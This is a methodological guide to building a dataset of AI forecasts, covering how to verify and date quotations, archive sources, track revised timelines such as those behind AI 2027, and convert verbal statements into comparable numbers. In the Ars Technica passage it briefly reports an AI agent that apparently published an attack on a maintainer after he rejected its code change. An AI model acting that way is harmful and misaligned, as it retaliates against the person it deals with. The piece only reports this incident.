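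The denial is more believable than the quotation, but neither is certain. A suitable entry would list Minsky as the alleged forecaster and Darrach as the reporter, with "disputed" in a status column and a link to Muehlhauser's account. Averages and hit rates should exclude the entry.

Muehlhauser's copy of the passage differs slightly from the magazine. In *Life*, the machine "will begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", but in his review it "will be able to educate itself", which makes the forecast slightly weaker. Compilers who paste a quote from a secondary source, even a careful one, also copy any changes to the wording.

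### How far famous quotations exaggerate

Muehlhauser tracked down the originals of many early forecasts to find out whether AI had a history of hype that should make people discount current predictions. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much hype some of the best-known quotations show.

Muehlhauser's main example besides the *Life* article is from 1960, when Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence comes from a passage about the jobs people would still have. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work in rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that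 Simon had human-level AI in mind.

The passage doesn't quite prove that. Comparative advantage concerns who does a job at lower relative cost, so people can keep a job that machines are also able to do. Simon separates the two points, describing what machines will be able to do "technologically" and what people will go on doing "economically". The context does rule out the usual reading of the quotation, that Simon expected machines to have taken over all work by 1980. If a compiler copies the whole paragraph instead of only the famous sentence, users can decide between these readings themselves.

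Unmarked cuts can also change a forecast. Minsky's 1967 sentence begins "Within a generation", continues "I am convinced, few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and ends with the claim that the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be substantially solved. In its entry for that year, Boys Who Cried AI joins the beginning to the end with no ellipsis. This removes a phrase that marks the sentence as Minsky's own conviction, along with the explanation of what he meant by "solved", which someone judging the forecast would need most.

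Other early forecasts were as optimistic as their reputation. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion of scientific progress. But people rarely quote the cautious statements of the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. The earliest known survey polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

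Secondary sources misrepresent sceptics too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a well-known report attacking AI research in 1965, and the histories that Muehlhauser read gave conflicting accounts of it. Some gave him the impression that Dreyfus had argued badly and that the field was right to ignore him. When Muehlhauser read the report itself, he found its criticisms largely correct. He warns readers not to rely only on later descriptions of Dreyfus's claims, because many badly misrepresent them.

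### Jokes, hopes and plans

An accurate, correctly attributed quotation may still not be a forecast. Taylor's 2025 list has an entry under 2030 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI may kill everyone. The quotation begins "Five whole years", after which Taylor added "[until the end of humanity]". Yudkowsky then remarks that this is a lot of time and "way out of line with industry estimates". He was making fun of how soon AI companies expect to build extremely powerful systems.

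Taylor notes on the entry that Yudkowsky called the remark "partially tongue-in-cheek". Taylor adds that, judging by Yudkowsky's follow-up, he would invest more for the long term if he thought superintelligent AI was five years away. The remark may well reflect a real belief that time is short. But in it Yudkowsky treats five years as surprisingly generous, so if it implies a date, that date is earlier than 2030.

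Readers of Taylor's post see the note next to the quotation. In a spreadsheet, the note and the year 2030 would be in separate cells, and a formula that averages target dates would use only the year. It's safer to leave the target date blank, or to move the row to the second sheet for statements that aren't forecasts.

Hopes are even easier to mistake for forecasts than jokes are. Demis Hassabis appears in the same list under 2035 for saying that, with AI's help, "maybe we can cure all disease" in roughly ten years. "Maybe we can" describes only a possibility, so he won't have been wrong if diseases remain in 2035. He will also have earned much less credit for a cure by then than someone who gave it a probability of 80%.

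Another type of statement describes the speaker's own plans. Metaculus illustrates its public-figure pages with Joe Biden's statement that he planned to run for re-election. A record of whether politicians do what they announce is useful, but it shows little about their foresight, because the decision is partly theirs. The same applies to a company head who gives a release date for the company's next model.

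One column can cover all of these, with values such as "forecast", "joke", "hope", "plan" and "unclear". The compiler has to listen to the passage before choosing a value, because a written quotation usually leaves out the tone of voice and the question asked.

### Readings copied from another compiler

Datasets often draw on earlier datasets and can copy their interpretations along with their numbers. Aird drew heavily on the appendix by Beard and colleagues, but he also looked at what the original authors had written. His notes are in a copy of the database's rows that the forecaster Nuño Sempere stored in March 2021 (Sempere, 2021, *Daily commit*). One row has an estimate of 0.2% by Simpson. Aird's note says that Beard and colleagues "seem to imply this is about extinction", while the quotation suggests that Simpson meant a global catastrophe.

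A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster. Human extinction would be one, but humanity would survive most global catastrophes, so an estimate for global catastrophe is too high for extinction. If Aird had copied the appendix without checking it, his database would have repeated the apparent error, and two independent sources would have seemed to support it.

Aird also doubted the appendix's statement that the 2008 Oxford survey gave no time frame for several of its risks, including extinction through AI. Based on the wording of the original report, he thought the statement was incorrect, though he wasn't certain. He left the disagreement in the row with a link to the report, so anyone can read it and decide.

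The rows also show how to record hedges well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the risk from AI at about 10%, and Aird added Christiano's comment that he had made the number up and would give a different one if asked again. For Rohin Shah, another researcher, Aird gives about 5% and warns that this is his own interpretation of comments that "may not have been meant to be taken very literally". Stuart Armstrong had put the probability that AI "is an existential risk" at 5% to 30%. Taken literally, that is the chance that a danger exists, but Aird assumed that Armstrong meant the chance of the disaster itself and noted the assumption.

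Many of the links are precise too. The link for the investor Jaan Tallinn's estimate opens a video at 14 minutes and 14 seconds, and the row for a 2014 Armstrong interview gives a start time of 39:40. The book citations are much less precise. For the estimates by Toby Ord and Martin Rees, the link in Sempere's copy leads back to Aird's own spreadsheet, and the rows give no page number, so a reader who wants to check them has to search a whole book.

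Aird also converted every estimate into a percentage. In the introduction to the live spreadsheet, he explains that he gives the forecaster's original form in brackets where it was different and that any bold type is his, and he asks readers to leave a comment if they think he has misinterpreted someone. The general rule is to keep the forecaster's words in one column and the compiler's interpretation in another, so that anyone who later copies the dataset can take the words alone.

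### Quotations that nobody said

Until recently, a direct quotation in a reputable publication was decent evidence that somebody had said something like it, though there were exceptions, such as the *Life* article. In an older case, described in MIT Technology Review's *Appendix B*, a reporter explains that he had drafted a placeholder quotation from written material about the man in question and forgotten to remove it before publication. Language models have made this kind of accident much easier, because they produce fluent quotations in the right style even when nobody has asked them to invent any.

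On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular plotting library. He had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, which then seemed to publish an attack on him. The story quoted him as predicting on his blog that, as autonomous systems spread, "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the sentence does not appear in the blog, and Shambaugh says he never said or wrote the quotations attributed to him.

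A compiler of AI forecasts could easily have logged that sentence. It came with a named speaker, a date, a respected outlet and a claim about the future. The story linked to the blog, so the compiler could have checked the sentence by opening the link and searching the page for a few of the words.

Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) confirms that an AI tool generated the quotations. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistakenly used a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's words. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, a digest of the coverage, adds that he had been trying out an AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material". Ars Technica later dismissed him, according to Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving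 Fabricated Quotes* (2026). Compilers who use a language model to collect quotations are doing the same task, so they need to search the source for each quotation before they enter it.

The Danish newspaper Berlingske had similar trouble in May 2026, when a journalist misused an AI tool and the paper published invented quotations, passages and people in an article about drinking water. According to B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026), an outside consultant then examined the journalist's other work since the start of the year and found no more errors of that kind.

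Quotations in books are no more reliable. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, admits that 26 quotations in his book did not hold up, despite five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors mostly look at the manuscript, so they can correct a false quotation's punctuation without opening its source.

Sometimes the quoted expert does not exist. Waugh (2026) exposed one such psychology expert in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*. In a case like that, the quotation may match what the "expert" sent the journalist word for word, so comparing texts would not reveal the problem. To check an unfamiliar name, a compiler should look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a video of a talk at a known event or a page on an employer's website.

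News reports are still useful, because many forecasts were made only when a journalist asked for them, and there may be no public recording. Those entries can stay in the sheet as reports, ranked one level below recordings and transcripts. Before relying on one, it helps to search for a correction or retraction. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes a running list of AI mistakes by news outlets and can be a first place to look.

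### Saving a copy

Ars Technica removed the whole story on the day it appeared, and the link soon led to an error page. Anyone who had logged the Shambaugh quotation with only a link would have had no way to tell where it came from. Aftermath noted that an archived copy was still readable, and that news sites normally correct an inaccurate story and leave it online.

But the archived copy preserves the story as it was before the retraction, with the false quotations in place and no warning. An archived copy proves only that a page carried certain words on a certain day, not that they were true. The sheet should include the original link as well as the archived one, and the compiler should open the originals again before publishing any results.

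Sources also move to new web addresses. Muehlhauser's review was on the website of Open Philanthropy, which has since become Coefficient Giving, and the same text is now at a new address. An editor's note on a companion article, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), mentions the change of name. A reader with a dead link and no author or title might never find the new page, so the sheet should record the author and title as text, not only inside a link.

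Muehlhauser's review ends with a list of about a hundred documents, and all but about ten have an archive link beside the ordinary one. One exception is the issue of *Life* with Darrach's article, the most disputed source in the review. A scan of the article survives on another website, but Minsky's rebuttal may be lost, since Muehlhauser ends by asking whether anyone still has a copy and what it says. A copy would be the best evidence of exactly what Minsky denied.

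It's best to save the copy on the day of the entry and open it straight away, because an archive can miss the part of a page that matters. A saved page may have an empty frame where the video was, or a heading without the list of names that loads after the page opens. A saved spreadsheet may contain only its first tab. Archives generally can't get past a login, and publishers can block them. If the automatic copy fails, a screenshot or downloaded file can replace it, with the date and original address written next to it.

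For a recording, the compiler should also type the passage into the sheet, from the question to the end of the answer. This takes a few minutes. If the video later disappears, users will still have the speaker's hedges and the context, although they will have to trust the compiler's typing. Keeping a second copy of the file in a different place protects against losing the archive, and comparing the two copies can show whether one has changed.

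The dataset needs the same protection as its sources. Aird's spreadsheet is a live document, last updated on 1 May 2023, and shows only the current version of each row. Sempere's copy is in Git, which records every change to a file. Readers can compare the old and new text of the altered rows and see that the changes to Aird's notes on 16 March 2021 only added line breaks.

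## Recording when a forecast was made and when it falls due

Sempere's copy shows when Aird's notes changed, but not when Christiano or Shah made the estimates that the notes describe. A forecast has several dates, and if a sheet has only one date column, different rows will end up with different kinds of date.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, keeps most of these dates apart. Its entry for Hinton's radiology forecast would fill five columns (the ledger gives only the year for the first and third, so the month and day come from the Toronto conference):

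| Field | Meaning | Hinton's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Statement date | The day the forecaster said or wrote it | 27 October 2016 |
| Publication date | The day the source appeared | December 2022 |
| Target date | The date by which the event should happen | October 2021 |
| Entry added | The day the compiler created the row | 24 June 2026 |
| Source last checked | The day someone last opened the source | 2 July 2026, the date of the archive copy |

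The source is a university news article that quoted Hinton six years after he spoke. A compiler with one date column might well enter December 2022, the article's date. "Within five years" would then run to December 2027, and the forecast would still be open.

The date of entry shows whether the compiler could already have known the result. The compiler added Hinton's forecast to the ledger more than four years after its target date, when radiologists were clearly still employed. People remember spectacular failures better than quiet ones, so rows added once the result is known can make forecasters look less accurate than they were. Users can use this column to calculate separate hit rates for rows added before and after their target dates.

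The last column is there because sources change. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, on 3 April 2025, and its web page still has that date at the top. A note further down, about the authors' forecasts, is labelled as an addition of 22 November 2025, but it links to forecasts dated 26 January 2026, so somebody must have edited the note again without changing the label.

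### Statement date and publication date

Suppose a podcast guest says in March 2026 that some capability will arrive within a year, and the episode comes out in September. Counting from the release date gives the guest until September 2027, six months longer than the forecast allowed. If the capability arrives in June 2027, the forecast will be wrongly marked correct. Users will also assume that the guest had seen everything released over the summer. The gap can be longer for books, because an author may finish the manuscript a year before printing.

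Often a compiler can find only the publication date. The statement date should then read "on or before" that day. Hosts sometimes mention when they recorded an episode, and many authors date their prefaces, which can narrow down the statement date.

Reprints cause bigger errors. Writers often cite Herbert Simon's line about machines doing any work a man can do "within twenty years" to a 1965 book of his, which makes it due in 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which makes it due in 1980. Both dates could be right if the book reprinted an earlier passage. Comparing the sentence in both publications would settle it. Until then, the row can list 1980 as the earliest due date and 1985 as the latest, with the reason in the notes.

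Whether Simon's forecast fell due in 1980 or 1985 doesn't affect the verdict, because machines could not do all human work in either year, but it does affect any study of forecast horizons. A compiler who takes the statement date from the 1965 book and the due date from an article that says 1980 will turn a twenty-year forecast into a fifteen-year one. The 1965 printing should count as a second forecast only if there is evidence that Simon reconsidered the figure and kept it.

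Forecasters also describe their own past views, and these are easy to enter under the wrong date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo a median of 2029 in August 2021. The supporting quotation begins "When I wrote this story", and the same sentence appears under December 2022, so it seems to be a recollection from sixteen months later. Another entry quotes him on his median when he joined OpenAI "in early 2022", but the next entry says he joined in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says OpenAI hired him about a year after the 2021 story, which falls between the two. The spreadsheet should list the day of a recollection as the statement date and put the period recalled in the notes. A recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the time, because people may remember their old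 forecasts as closer to their current ones.

### Turning "in five to ten years" into dates

Many forecasts count from the day the forecaster made them, so the compiler has to work out the target date. Adding the shorter period to the statement date gives the earliest target date, and adding the longer period gives the latest. "Within" has no shorter period, so its earliest target date is the statement date itself. These examples are from jessicata's 2025 list:

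| Forecaster and phrase | Statement date | Earliest target date | Latest target date | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testingthewaters, a LessWrong user: "within 6 months" | about 1 August 2025 | about 1 August 2025 | 1 February 2026 | day |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: "In 3 to 6 months" | March 2025 | June 2025 | September 2025 | month |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI: "during this president's term" | 2025 | 2025 | 20 January 2029 | day, for the latest date |
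| Daniel Kokotajlo: "in the next 5-10 years" | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | year |
| Bindu Reddy, an entrepreneur: "at least 18 months away" | 2025 | July 2026 to June 2027 | none | year, for the statement date |

Reddy's forecast only rules out an early arrival, so it has no latest date. Taylor lists it under 2026. If the event did not happen by the end of that year, Reddy would still be right, but a user who read 2026 as the expected arrival date would count the forecast as wrong.

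Taylor usually files a range under its latest year. Ilya Sutskever's "Five to twenty" years, for AI that learns as well as a human, is under 2045, and Steven Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next paradigm in AI is under 2050. The latest year is a good date for grading, since nobody can call the forecast wrong before then, but it is a poor guide to what the forecaster expects. Kokotajlo's "5-10 years" is under 2035, but according to AI Futures Project his median for AGI was 2027 at the start of 2025 and about 2030 by November. If the sheet records both ends of the range, readers don't have to treat the grading date as a best guess.

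In a forecast made in the 2020s, "this decade" ends on 31 December 2029 by the usual count, or a year later if decades start with a year ending in 1. Taylor lists a forecast by METR for "the end of this decade" under 2029, but one by Altman about "the second half of the decade" under 2030. The codebook, which defines every column, should specify which end date to use. "Within a decade" normally means within ten years of the statement.

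An uncertain statement date makes the target date just as uncertain. If a statement is known only to date from 2025, "within six months" could expire on any day from July 2025 to the end of June 2026, a range twice as long as the forecast itself. The same gap hardly matters for a twenty-year forecast, so finding the exact day is most worthwhile for short forecasts.

The precision column records whether a date is good to the day, the month or the year, or is only approximate. This needs its own column because spreadsheet programs can turn a bare year into a full date. AI Futures Project treats a bare year as its midpoint, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. This convention is reasonable, but it can make a forecast appear to change when it hasn't. In August 2025 Kokotajlo's median was about the end of 2029, which the group plots as 2030.0. In November he said "around 2030", which becomes 2030.5. The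 half-year delay on the chart may reflect only a change of wording.

### Two errors that readers caught

An earlier copy of jessicata's list still has the misread Forethought forecast under 2035, although the decade of fast progress it predicts starts only once AI is powerful enough. If that happened in 2032, the forecast would run until 2042, and someone grading it in 2035 would be seven years early.

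Forethought asks readers to imagine a century of inventions compressed into the decade after 1925, then does the same with the century up to 2125. Taylor had mistaken this thought experiment for a dated forecast. The replacement entry, also by Forethought, concerns how much further companies can scale up training, "likely well within a decade from now". That decade starts on the statement date, so 2035 is the correct due year.

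If a forecast is timed from an event, like the original one, its target date should stay blank until the event happens and the compiler can fill it in. One extra column can name the event and another can give the time allowed after it. The corrected list still has at least one entry that combines a forecast timed from an event with one that has its own target date. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks "we've got about 5 years" until "the real AI", and that human extinction will probably follow "within a few years of its development". The whole quotation is listed under 2030, but only the first half is due then, so the second half needs its own row.

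The other error was judging a forecast before it was due. Testingthewaters had forecast that within six months a line of research would produce a small language model that was about as good as GPT-4 and kept learning as it ran. In the earlier copy, Taylor listed this among the predictions made in 2025 about 2025 and marked it "False". After Testingthewaters pointed out that the deadline was 1 February 2026, Taylor removed the verdict, moved the entry to 2026 and added "[Feb 2026]" to the quotation.

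The original post spelled out the date, but the sentence Taylor quoted had only the relative phrase. If the statement date had been in its own column, a reader could have counted six months from August and seen that the forecast ran into the next year. A formula can also flag any row in which someone has marked a forecast false before its latest target date. The formula should apply only to forecasts that something will happen by a certain date, since these can come true early but can't fail early. A forecast that something won't happen by a certain date can fail early, but it can't come true until that date has passed.

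### Why a revised forecast needs a new row

Overwriting an old forecast with a new one erases the old statement date and horizon, and lets the forecaster get credit for the correction without the error being counted. *AI 2027* is a good test of a sheet's design because its authors have changed their forecasts often and in both directions.

The scenario has AI automating coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, have a public history of medians, meaning the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of having happened. In this table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

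| Statement date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | AGI |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | AGI |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | | AGI |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | AGI |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Automated coder |
| August 2026 | end of 2028 | | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2026 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

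The first five rows come from AI Futures Project's history. The sixth comes from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), whose headline event is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Without the last column, Kokotajlo's forecast would seem to have moved two and a half years earlier between January and April. His median for AGI moved by only about a year and a half, to around the middle of 2029, and the rest of the apparent change comes from the switch to an earlier milestone. He and Lifland had come to expect faster progress partly because AI was completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had predicted.

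Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's forecasts changed very little in August, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they announced that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it down. They had not been clear about this earlier. Some of them had assumed it, but their supplementary materials, which they have since edited, implied otherwise. The August row should therefore record this condition, and the earlier rows should have "unclear" in that column, because applying the new condition to the old forecasts would be a guess.

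The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the milestone an even chance of arriving before 2029.

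They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, as defined in the table, would arrive before 2028. That range doesn't give any one author's median, because it doesn't show who gave which probability. A 65% chance puts the median before 2028, while a 35% chance puts it later. A compiler should look up each author's own forecast or leave the cell blank.

If someone had kept a single row for the group and overwritten it with each new forecast, it might have read 2027 in April 2025, 2030 that winter and 2027 again now. Anyone opening it today would think the forecast had never changed. The rounded dates in FutureSearch's chart would also hide the smaller changes. The authors keep older forecasts on separate pages whose web addresses include the forecaster's name and the date, so a compiler can link each row to the version it came from.

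### The title year and the medians

The 2027 at the start of that imaginary row would have been a mistake even in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. According to the note that Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the scenario, 2027 was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely.

The mode can come before the median because AI could arrive very late but can't arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2025, 15% to 2026, 20% to 2027 and 15% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 45% over later decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely year, but the median is 2028, because the cumulative probability is only 40% at the end of 2027 and passes 50% during 2028. Both years correctly describe the forecast, so if two people held it, comparing one's mode with the other's median would make them appear to disagree.

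Several newspapers made that comparison in January 2026, when they reported on AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). This new version of the group's forecasting model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, described Kokotajlo as rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". He had become less bullish, with his median moving about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from the title year adds another year to the change.

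TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. These dates match a model run that Lifland published with every setting at his own median value, which gave May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. They were neither Kokotajlo's forecast nor, strictly, Lifland's. Lifland's own median for AGI was January 2035, six months after the run's date for superintelligence, even though superintelligence is a harder milestone. A sheet that includes such dates needs to mark them as model output, separate from the forecaster's own estimates, which allow for the model's faults.

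The authors accept part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They wrote to each publication they had criticised. One author reports in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that only one publication replied, and that it denied any error.

The Independent quoted Kokotajlo saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and presented this as his explanation of the new model's results, but he had posted it in November 2025, before the model came out. A compiler who took the quotation from the newspaper and used the article's date would enter his November forecast as a January one.

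## Turning a statement into comparable numbers

An entry can have the right name, source and dates and still be impossible to compare with the row below it. In jessicata's 2025 list, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Sam Altman thinks AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term". Ege Erdil gives about a 30% chance that AI will fully automate remote work within ten years. Altman gives no numerical probability, and Erdil is forecasting a different event. Anyone who wants to sort or average these statements has to convert them into the same kind of number, which the forecasters themselves did not do.

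Sensible people differ on how to code a statement as a number, so the exact quotation and the coded value need separate columns. If only the coded values are kept, nobody can tell whether the forecaster gave a date or the compiler worked it out, or code the statements again under a different rule. Formulas use only the coded column, so its cell should stay blank whenever the quotation doesn't support a number.

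### One "median" year

For the MIRI dataset, Armstrong reduced every dated statement to a single year, which he called the median estimate for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala give his rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's.
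- If the only date was for partial or superintelligent AI, he used it without correction.
- If the phrase was something like "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source and decided whether it meant a range or an end date.

Armstrong asked anyone who recoded the data to set their criteria before they started, and to publish the years they arrived at whether these were close to his or very different.

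His rules give nearly every statement a number, which makes charts and averages easy. The last rule causes the most trouble. "Within forty years", said in 2012, becomes 2032 if it is read as a range and 2052 if it is read as an end date. The choice can affect one of the main findings. Armstrong and Sotala report that 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and only the first reading would add this statement to that group. They don't report how many statements needed such a decision.

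### An earliest and a latest year

AI Impacts tried to read less into each statement by looking for one or both of two claims. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies AI is more likely than not to have arrived. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which a statement implies AI is less likely than not to have arrived. Few forecasters use this language, so the coding was still rough.

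The table shows five sentences coded both ways, as if someone had said each in 2012. The first four are AI Impacts' own examples. The fifth applies the definitions to a range, and the "median" column applies Armstrong's rules.

| Sentence | "Median" | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not be here by 2080 | 2080, the only year mentioned | blank | 2080 |
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
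| AI will come within about 100 years | 2062 as a range, 2112 as an end date | 2112 | blank |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000AD | 2506 as a range, 3000 as an end date | 3000 | blank |
| AI will arrive between 2030 and 2045 | 2037 | 2045 | 2030 |

The names are confusing at first, because the "minimum" probable year is an upper limit on what the speaker believes. Someone who expects AI within 100 years would give it an even chance by 2112 at the latest, and perhaps by 2040. The maxIY is a lower limit in the same way. For a consistent speaker, then, the true median lies between the maxIY and the minPY:

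maxIY ≤ true median ≤ minPY

"About 2045" puts the median at a single year, while "not by 2080" means only that it falls sometime after 2080. Statisticians call the second kind of value censored, and they have methods for analysing such values without making up an exact year.

These are the results for the MIRI data, before and after AI Impacts edited the file:

| Coding | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
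| Armstrong's "median", original file | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's "median", edited file | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY, edited file | 2067 | 2037 |
| maxIY, edited file | 2067 | 2033 |

In the edited file, changing the scheme moves the median by three to seven years and the mean by 21. AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates dominate them. If one of 65 entries changes from 2037 to 3000, the mean rises by almost 15 years. If the coder instead reads "before 3000AD" as a range and enters 2506, the mean rises by about seven years. The median hardly moves in either case, so it's the safer figure to report.

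Each scheme distorts forecasts differently. Armstrong's can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, and AI Impacts doubts that people who use these phrases disagree by nearly that much. His scheme also turns "not by 2080" into an expected arrival in 2080, though the speaker has only ruled out earlier years.

The minPY tends to be too late. A person who says AI will "obviously" exist before 3000 presumably expects it much sooner, but a user who sees only the coded year can easily miss this. An interviewer's choice of year can also make the minPY too late. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020. If an interviewer asks about 2060 and the person says yes, the coder enters 2060. The survey dates that AI Impacts compared with these statements are often people's true medians, so the real gap between the two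 could be wider than the decade or so it found.

A new sheet should record both minPY and maxIY, leaving one blank if the statement gives only the other. Users who want a single year can calculate the midpoint themselves, whereas they couldn't recover the two limits if the sheet stored only a midpoint.

### Percentages, odds and bets

Aird keeps the forecaster's original form in brackets beside a converted percentage, which is useful because conversion can make a forecast look more precise than it was. For example, "one in six" sounds like a round figure, but converting it gives 16.7%, which looks like the result of a calculation.

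Several forecasts in jessicata's list are hard to convert to a single probability. Guive Assadi gives a "<30% chance" of US unemployment above 10% for any six months in the next five years. This is an upper limit, so entering 30% would turn it into an estimate. David Patterson sees "zero chance we won't reach AGI" by the end of 2026, which is 100% if he meant it literally. Tamay Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, "at 3:1 odds in my favor". If those terms pay him three dollars for every dollar he risks, he breaks even at a probability of 25%. The bet would then show only that he thought the probability was above 25%, though a compiler could easily enter it as 75%.

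The physicist Frank Tipler gave no number. In July 2020 Pablo Stafforini, a reader of MichaelA's post, sent in a remark by Tipler from William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*: "I now think we humans will be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation to the database but left the estimate column blank.

One could read Tipler as giving a probability above 50%. Aird wasn't confident that people who say "I think X will happen" mean this, since they may only mean that others should take the possibility more seriously. He also suspected that people who give no figure have often spent little time on how likely the event is, or on exactly what it is. Tipler might have meant extinction, or only the end of civilisation as we know it. (Aird has some of the same doubts about people who do give figures.)

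AI Impacts' scheme would treat a sentence like Tipler's as "more likely than not by 2100". But its *AI Timeline Surveys* describes three surveys that asked when AI would arrive without mentioning a probability, and says it is unclear whether the answers mean the same as a 50% estimate. Aird left the cell blank, which is the better choice for a column of percentages, because any figure there, even 51%, would be his and not Tipler's. He could have written "probably above 50%" in a separate column for interpretations, where readers would not have mistaken it for Tipler's own estimate.

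### How likely is "likely"?

Most forecasters are less blunt than Tipler and use a word such as "likely", "probably" or "possible". There are several standard tables for converting these words to numbers, and they give different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three. "Likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% to NATO. One of Taylor's entries includes both a word and a number. Aidan McLau thought it "likely (p=.6)" that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. His 60% is at the bottom of NATO's range and below the other two.

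Individuals differ far more than the tables do in the numbers they attach to a word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters put "likely" at 50% or less, and the lowest answer was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecast users gave figures from below 10% to 100%. One explanation in the study is that some professionals regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. People may similarly use stronger words for a 10% chance of human extinction than for a 10% chance of a new benchmark record.

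Medical research finds the same spread. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled studies in which people put numbers on such terms. "Very likely" averaged 84% and "rare" averaged 10%, but answers varied widely within and between studies. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's readings of the IPCC's terms matched the IPCC's table poorly, and showing them the table helped only slightly. They tended to read the high terms too low and the low terms too high.

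A compiler could try to learn how each forecaster uses words such as "likely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which suggest that individuals use these words fairly consistently, even though they differ from one another. If so, McLau's 60% would be some guide to what he means by "likely" elsewhere. But other studies find that the meaning shifts with context, such as how common the reader thinks the event is, so a figure borrowed from another statement should at most be recorded as a note in the row.

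The choice of number also affects any score calculated later. Suppose a forecaster calls something "very likely" and it doesn't happen. If the compiler codes the phrase as 95%, which fits the IPCC's table, the squared error is 0.90. At the medical average of 84%, it is 0.71. Over many such rows, the forecaster's Brier score would partly reflect which table the compiler chose.

Language models don't solve this problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 probability expressions to 19 models and compared their numbers with an average from 20 studies of people. The models tended to assign higher probabilities than people do, so the numbers in a sheet coded by a model may be too high. The models' answers varied most for "possible", which people also find hard to put a number on.

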